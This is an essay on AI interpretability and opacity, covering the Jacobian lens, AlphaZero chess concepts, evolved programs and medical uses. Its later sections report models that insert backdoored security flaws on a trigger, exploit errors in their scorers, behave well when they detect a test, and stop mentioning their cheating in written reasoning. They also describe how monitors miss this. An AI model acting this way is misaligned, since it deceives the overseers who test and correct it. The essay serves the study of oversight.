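In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity there would change the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged these slopes over 1,000 passages to get one table of numbers, J. To read the activity h, they compute

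lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning final activity into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The averaging matters because it removes much of what is peculiar to any one passage.

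The lens often lists words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the model's activity, leaving everything else in it unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

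To test whether the spider direction partly encodes "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The spider swap took effect in earlier layers than the answer swap, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

They also tested whether these directions affect the answer more than other ways the model might represent "spider". They built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers also held the lens directions fixed. So most of what the model encodes about a concept seems to have little direct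 influence on this kind of reasoning.

Some tasks do not depend on these directions. Given a passage in Spanish and asked for an author who wrote in that language, the model named Gabriel García Márquez. When the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many processes can read. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

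The lens is designed to find directions that affect words, so it isn't surprising that they affect what the model reports. The main finding is that they also carry unspoken steps, though this doesn't hold everywhere. In a broader test, the researchers applied the same swap across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and worked badly for numbers.

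Gurnee and colleagues state several limits:

- The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and some concepts may not show up at all.
- It gives a list without relations. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear, but the list doesn't show how the model connects them.
- Some readings make no sense, and nobody knows whether they are noise or something people fail to recognise.
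- In roughly the first third of the layers the lens finds little, which may be a fact about the model or a fault of the lens.

They also don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model, because a harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass these directions, just as writing Spanish does.

### Tests by other researchers

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Othello study on "mine" and "yours" and worked on DeepMind's report about autoencoders, wrote one of the outside reviews Anthropic requested. For *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), he repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 passages to build the lens. He considers the evidence for unspoken intermediate steps strong, though on some of his prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He expects the lens to miss some concepts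 and show others that aren't there, and recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". His group also found that the lens showed these tokens after ambiguous lines, often shortly before "song" or "poem". Suppressing them made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was given. This preliminary result suggests that a lens restricted to English words misses some of what a model represents.

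Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, reran the tests on the same Qwen model and on two looped models, which pass their activity through the same layers repeatedly. They found similar directions in all three. They also showed how a negative result can mislead. In one looped model, a lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation for the first three of four loops, but lenses aimed at the end of each loop found meaningful words from the second loop on. In another test, removing one direction seemed to have no effect, but removing ten did. Researchers need to rule out errors like these before using such a tool to argue that a model is not representing something.

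*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that in nine models that handle pictures and text, the next word becomes readable mainly within the layers the paper identifies as the workspace. Those readings also helped to locate the layers, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports the least favourable result. In 33 of 34 layers across two small models from 2019, the Jacobian lens predicted the model's next token less well than the logit lens, an older method that treats every layer as if it were the last. It also predicted later tokens less well. But the author, who isn't an AI researcher, didn't test unspoken steps or swaps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a reason to check the Jacobian lens on each new model, but it hardly refutes the method.

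The output of these tools is hardest to check on commercial models, where people most want to use them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about a related method that describes a network's activity in sentences. Researchers can test the method on a model in which they have planted a hidden goal, because they know the right answer. They don't know it for a commercial model, so they can't tell directly whether a reported suspicion or plan is real. The same objection applies to the Jacobian lens, although interventions can at least show whether a reported concept affects what the model does.

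### Chess ideas that people learned from a machine

All of these methods describe a network in terms people already have. In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero's chess network that people lacked. They compared the line of play AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and looked for directions in the network's activity that separated the two. This gave them candidate concepts without anyone having to name them.

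They then kept only concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. The great majority of candidates failed this test. A concept also had to be new. They judged it new if activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its direction better than activity from human games could.

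Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied similar puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first. They had no definitions of the concepts, so they had to learn them from examples. Some of the concepts involved giving up material or making odd-looking quiet moves for a long-term advantage.

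The study had only four players, and without a comparison group, some of their improvement could have come from practice or from learning to expect unusual moves. The researchers also chose concepts that were easy to teach. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that people can never learn concepts formed by a machine. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge could be taught this way, and the four players were among the best in the world.

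### Evolving programs for people to read

Evolved programs can be easier to read than networks, because a formula such as 3x² + y consists of symbols whose meaning people already know. But these programs tend to grow needlessly long, a problem called bloat, so researchers in explainable genetic programming include size in the score. Suppose one formula has an error of 0.10 and 7 symbols, while another has an error of 0.09 and 60 symbols. If each symbol adds 0.001 to the error, the scores are 0.107 and 0.15, and the shorter formula is preferred because its score is lower. Other methods present the most accurate formula found at each size, so that a person can decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter one.

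A shorter formula isn't always easier to read. Most people would find x + y + z + w easier to follow than sin(log x), even though it has more symbols. In 2020, Marco Virgolin and colleagues asked people to work with formulas and used their answers to build a measure of readability. It takes into account a formula's length, its use of operations like sines and logarithms, and how deeply those operations are nested. An evolutionary algorithm can then select formulas that score well on this measure.

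In a 2022 survey, Yi Mei and colleagues distinguished evolving a readable model from the start from evolving a readable explanation of an existing black box. Pablo Lemos and colleagues took the second approach the same year with the solar system. They trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the sun, planets and large moons, then evolved formulas to match the forces the network had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. This contrasts with the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. But Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's second and third laws into their network, so they knew which part of it represented forces. An evolved formula may also match a network closely on the available data but differ from it on other data.

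Ryan Zhou and colleagues' 2024 survey of the wider field added the opposite task, explaining evolution itself. People who use an evolved timetable or aircraft part may want to know why the search selected it and which features they could change without harm. A computer can store every ancestor of an evolved design, which gives researchers unusually good records for answering such questions. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Christoph Ofria and colleagues used such records to study populations of small evolving programs. A complicated logical operation had evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. They traced a successful program back through its ancestors and disabled its instructions one at a time to see which ones the operation needed. Some mutations that were harmful when they occurred were steps towards the operation. A history like this explains where a part came from, but it may still be unclear how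 the finished parts work together.

### Readable code from an unreadable network

Language models have changed evolutionary search for programs by taking the place of random mutation. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, people supply a starting program and a way to score it. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to the code. These changes are more likely to make sense than random ones because the model has learned from code that people wrote. The system then runs and scores each new program and keeps the promising ones for further changes.

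One result was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If c is the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would take 20 percent of both on one machine, but 10 percent of the processing power and 40 percent of the memory on another. The scores are −2.4 and −4.75, so it goes to the first. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule avoids using up a machine's memory while leaving processors idle. Google said the rule recovered 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing capacity on average, and that it preferred the rule to one from a neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug it.

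Nobody knows in detail why the language model proposed that formula, but an engineer can still judge it. Reading the code can also lead people to better results. FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, evolved programs that built large sets of points with a certain property. In 2023 its developers read the code of one program and noticed an unexpected symmetry in the set it built. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and found larger ones.

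Some products are less informative. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of that general kind, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, which found the new method as a long list of coefficients. Anyone can verify the list by multiplying it out, but it doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

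## Whether it matters that a system cannot be read

An engineer can use the 48-step method for multiplying matrices without knowing why 48 steps are enough, but a mathematician who wonders whether 47 would do needs to know more. Similarly, a scientist, a doctor and someone deciding whether an opaque network is safe to release may each need different things from it.

### Learning about the world from an opaque model

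Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Creel (2020) reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that physicists have considered letting neural networks choose which collisions to keep, and that some called this "a nightmare". Nobody can recover a discarded collision, so a network with an unnoticed bias could throw away the evidence for a new particle.

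Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that such scientists may lack. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system follows. Evolved programs often lack it, because people wrote the procedure for mutation and selection but not the resulting program. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, which reading the code would not reveal. Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on the electrical quirks of one chip, is an extreme case of missing run transparency.

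People can often get the kind of understanding they need without the others. Google researchers generated pictures of what an image network had learned to recognize as a dumbbell, and the dumbbells came with arms attached. The network had probably seen few dumbbells that nobody was lifting. The pictures didn't reveal which units were responsible, but they showed the engineers what was missing from the training photographs. The researchers judged the arms a mistake because the category the network had formed differed from their own, but Creel questions whether it was one, since people make dumbbells in order to lift them.

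Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, doubts that opacity is the main limit on scientific understanding. She begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a board. A coin moves if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the coins end up in separate clusters. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. Finding out whether they did requires studying cities, and knowing more about the model's program wouldn't help. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world "link uncertainty".

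She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records, but nobody knows why many of its patterns are associated with disease, so it mostly suggests ideas to test. The third guessed from photographs on dating sites whether people were gay. Shown five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was which 91 percent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also used grooming and how people pose for dating sites. Sullivan argues that if we learn different amounts from equally opaque networks, something other than opacity must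 explain the difference.

This shows that opacity isn't the only obstacle, but it may still be one. The third network looks like poor evidence for the hormone theory partly because people found out what it responded to. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, takes up Sullivan's analogy between such networks and toy models like Schelling's. One weakness of the analogy is that Schelling's proposed cause is explicit, so sociologists knew to ask people about their preferences. Nobody can test the causes behind Deep Patient's predictions until someone works out what they might be.

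Sullivan accepts that a model explains little if people know only its inputs and outputs. She thinks a general idea of what the network responds to is enough, and that researchers can get this from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. But these maps don't show how the network used those parts. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

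### Decisions about people

Rudin is mainly concerned with decisions that can ruin someone's life. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On that county's data, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of error.

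COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it, so it is weak evidence about networks that form their own representations. But it does show how opacity can hurt people. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain a mistake, and a defendant who doesn't know how the score works can't tell whether a mistake affected it. The score also doesn't include how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but some may not know they need to.

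Rudin argues that adding a second program to explain the first doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a score depends on age and criminal record, and both are correlated with race. The second program might reproduce the scores quite accurately from race alone. The court would then tell a defendant that his score was based on race, when the first program had never used race.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. Finding a readable one can take a lot of computing. The program that found the three rules penalised every extra rule, much as explainable genetic programming penalises longer formulas.

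This approach suits data that already consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences. People supplied those categories, and the computer only chose how to combine them. For photographs, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network identifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, because its head looks like that of a clay-coloured sparrow in a training picture. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. However, the network also learns how to judge similarity, and a person may not see the resemblance it finds.

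In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London took nearly the opposite view of medicine, arguing that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it's still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his verdict that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". The history of surgery gives him some support. Surgeons long removed as much of the breast as possible from cancer patients because of a theory about how the disease recurs, which clinical trials eventually showed to be false.

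But in a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, it mattered that a system could not be read. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was among the most accurate. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. Using the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put such patients in danger. The researchers decided not to use the network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

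More testing on similar records wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the prediction was correct for those records. London responds that doctors should use a program only for the exact task it was tested on. That's good advice, but somebody first has to notice that predicting who will die under current care is a different task from predicting who needs care, and in this case people noticed because they had a rule they could read.

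The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Drug trials typically measure whether patients get better, while tests of diagnostic software often measure only whether it gives the right diagnosis. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a more accurate program won't help patients if doctors ignore it or misread its output, so a slightly less accurate one that doctors understand may do more good. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes a similar case for approximate explanations, which can make doctors and software more accurate together. London also wants trials that measure patients' health, so both sides could settle many of these disputes by running such trials.

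Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity in medicine as a problem insofar as it makes software less reliable in new settings or leads doctors to make worse decisions. Maya Krishnan went further in 2020. According to Beisbart and Räz's *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), she argued that people can describe the goals they want interpretability to serve, such as less discrimination, without mentioning interpretability, and should pursue those goals directly. For example, a regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination can send it pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, without reading the bank's model. Beisbart and Räz call her conclusion "too quick", because interpretability might be useful for many purposes, as money is. Krishnan's advice works well where people can measure the goal, but nobody can measure what a system will do in circumstances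 that haven't arisen yet.

### What tests of behaviour leave open

Suppose an AI system completes 10,000 tests without doing anything harmful. If the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet, we can be 95 percent confident that it does harm in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. With a million uses a day, that could still mean almost 300 harmful actions a day. If the tests don't resemble later use, we can conclude very little from the calculation. A system might also behave well because it detects that it's being tested.

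In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and anyone who tested the models only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong. A few months later, researchers at Anthropic found that they could use a simple linear probe of a model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, without using the trigger to build the probe. But this behavior had been trained in deliberately, and one that arose by itself might be harder to detect.

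In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal was to exploit errors in the program that scored the model's answers. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The result suggests that examining a model's internals helps, though the training data may have helped just as much.

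Full access to a system isn't always enough either. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant a trigger that no practical amount of testing would find. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of model, even studying all the weights wouldn't reveal it.

### What developers say they rely on

Developers have begun to use internal evidence, mostly alongside tests of behaviour. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, which implies that it couldn't do so yet. That September, Anthropic described using interpretability to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's responses sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so researchers suppressed internal directions related to being tested. In some tests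 the model then misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour had depended partly on representing the situation as a test.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic examines the internals of new models for signs of deception before releasing them. He thought this was especially useful for predicting what a model would do in situations that nobody can test. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was more doubtful in May 2025, arguing that interpretability was unlikely to detect deception reliably and should be one safeguard among several. Interpretability tools still miss much of what a model does, which is consistent with his caution.

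### Reasoning that people can read

OpenAI has put a lot of weight on evidence that people can read without special tools. Recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a human language they learned from human text. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. It detected 95 percent of the cheating when it had access to the other model's reasoning, but only 60 percent when it had just the actions and results.

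Written reasoning is text the network generates, though, not a record of its computation, and the network may reach its answer in some other way. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

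In another of their experiments, models could earn rewards during training by giving wrong answers that matched a hint. They learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the experiment's six versions, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

A model can use a hint like the professor's opinion without working anything out in words. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later tried hints that took several steps to decipher, and the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to complicated plans than to simple biases. That would reassure people who worry about a model plotting to escape supervision more than it would help someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan.

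Training can make written reasoning less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but learned not to mention it. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, even if some of it is unpleasant to read.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This can happen even if a model isn't concealing anything, because it may do more of the work without writing it down or may write in its own shorthand. Astra wrote its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games in such a shorthand, though people who knew the games could still understand them.

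### Reasoning without words

Some researchers have deliberately removed the words. A language model normally picks a token, adds it to the text and reads it back before continuing. In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, described a model that can skip this step and feed its final internal activity straight back into its first layer. They used GPT-2, which chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 16 bits. The internal activity consists of 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold 12,288 bits, although the network surely uses far less.

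A written word also tends to commit the model to one next step, whereas its internal activity can represent several possible steps at once. On logic puzzles that required a search through many linked facts, the model that reasoned without words got 97 percent right, compared with about 78 percent for one that used them. On school mathematics problems it did worse, getting 34 percent right compared with 43 percent. These results come from a small, old model, so it's hard to say how much a large one would gain.

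Wordless reasoning is partly readable. Wang and Reid found meaningful words inside looped models, which also reuse their activity without turning it into text. But their results depended on where they applied the lens, while anyone can read ordinary text. In July 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to consider how easy a model's reasoning would be to monitor before adopting a new design. If wordless reasoning turns out to be much better or cheaper, following that advice will mean giving up some of those gains.

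### Whether self-made representations must be opaque

Several small networks have formed representations that people could understand, even though nobody had supplied them. People could figure out how the symmetry network's weights worked, and researchers could read Othello-GPT's board with linear probes once they thought in terms of "mine" and "yours".

Creel thinks some opacity will always remain, because the factors behind a machine's classifications differ in kind and scale from the reasons people give. The difference in kind may sometimes be temporary, as it was with "mine" and "yours", or with the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. The difference in scale is harder to overcome, because a person might understand any one of a million features and still be unable to follow how they all interact.

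There is also a mathematical reason to expect that some systems have no short explanation. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), so whatever language people use, fewer than one rule in 16 million can have a description that short. Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers, however, and a machine in a fairly orderly world probably doesn't need one of those. The calculation shows that not every system has a short explanation, but it doesn't show how often useful systems lack one.

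Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being readable, so most networks probably aren't. Developers can change the training goal to make a network use concepts that people have named, as concept bottleneck models do, but this sometimes lowers accuracy, and the network may still use distinctions that nobody has named. Or they can reward short formulas or regular patterns of activity and let the machine find its own categories. The second approach keeps more of the advantages of self-made representations, but people may still have to work out what the categories mean.

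Either approach could go wrong the way penalising a model's written reasoning did. If developers reward a network for activity that a tool can easily interpret, the network may learn to produce such activity while doing part of its work in activity the tool doesn't measure.
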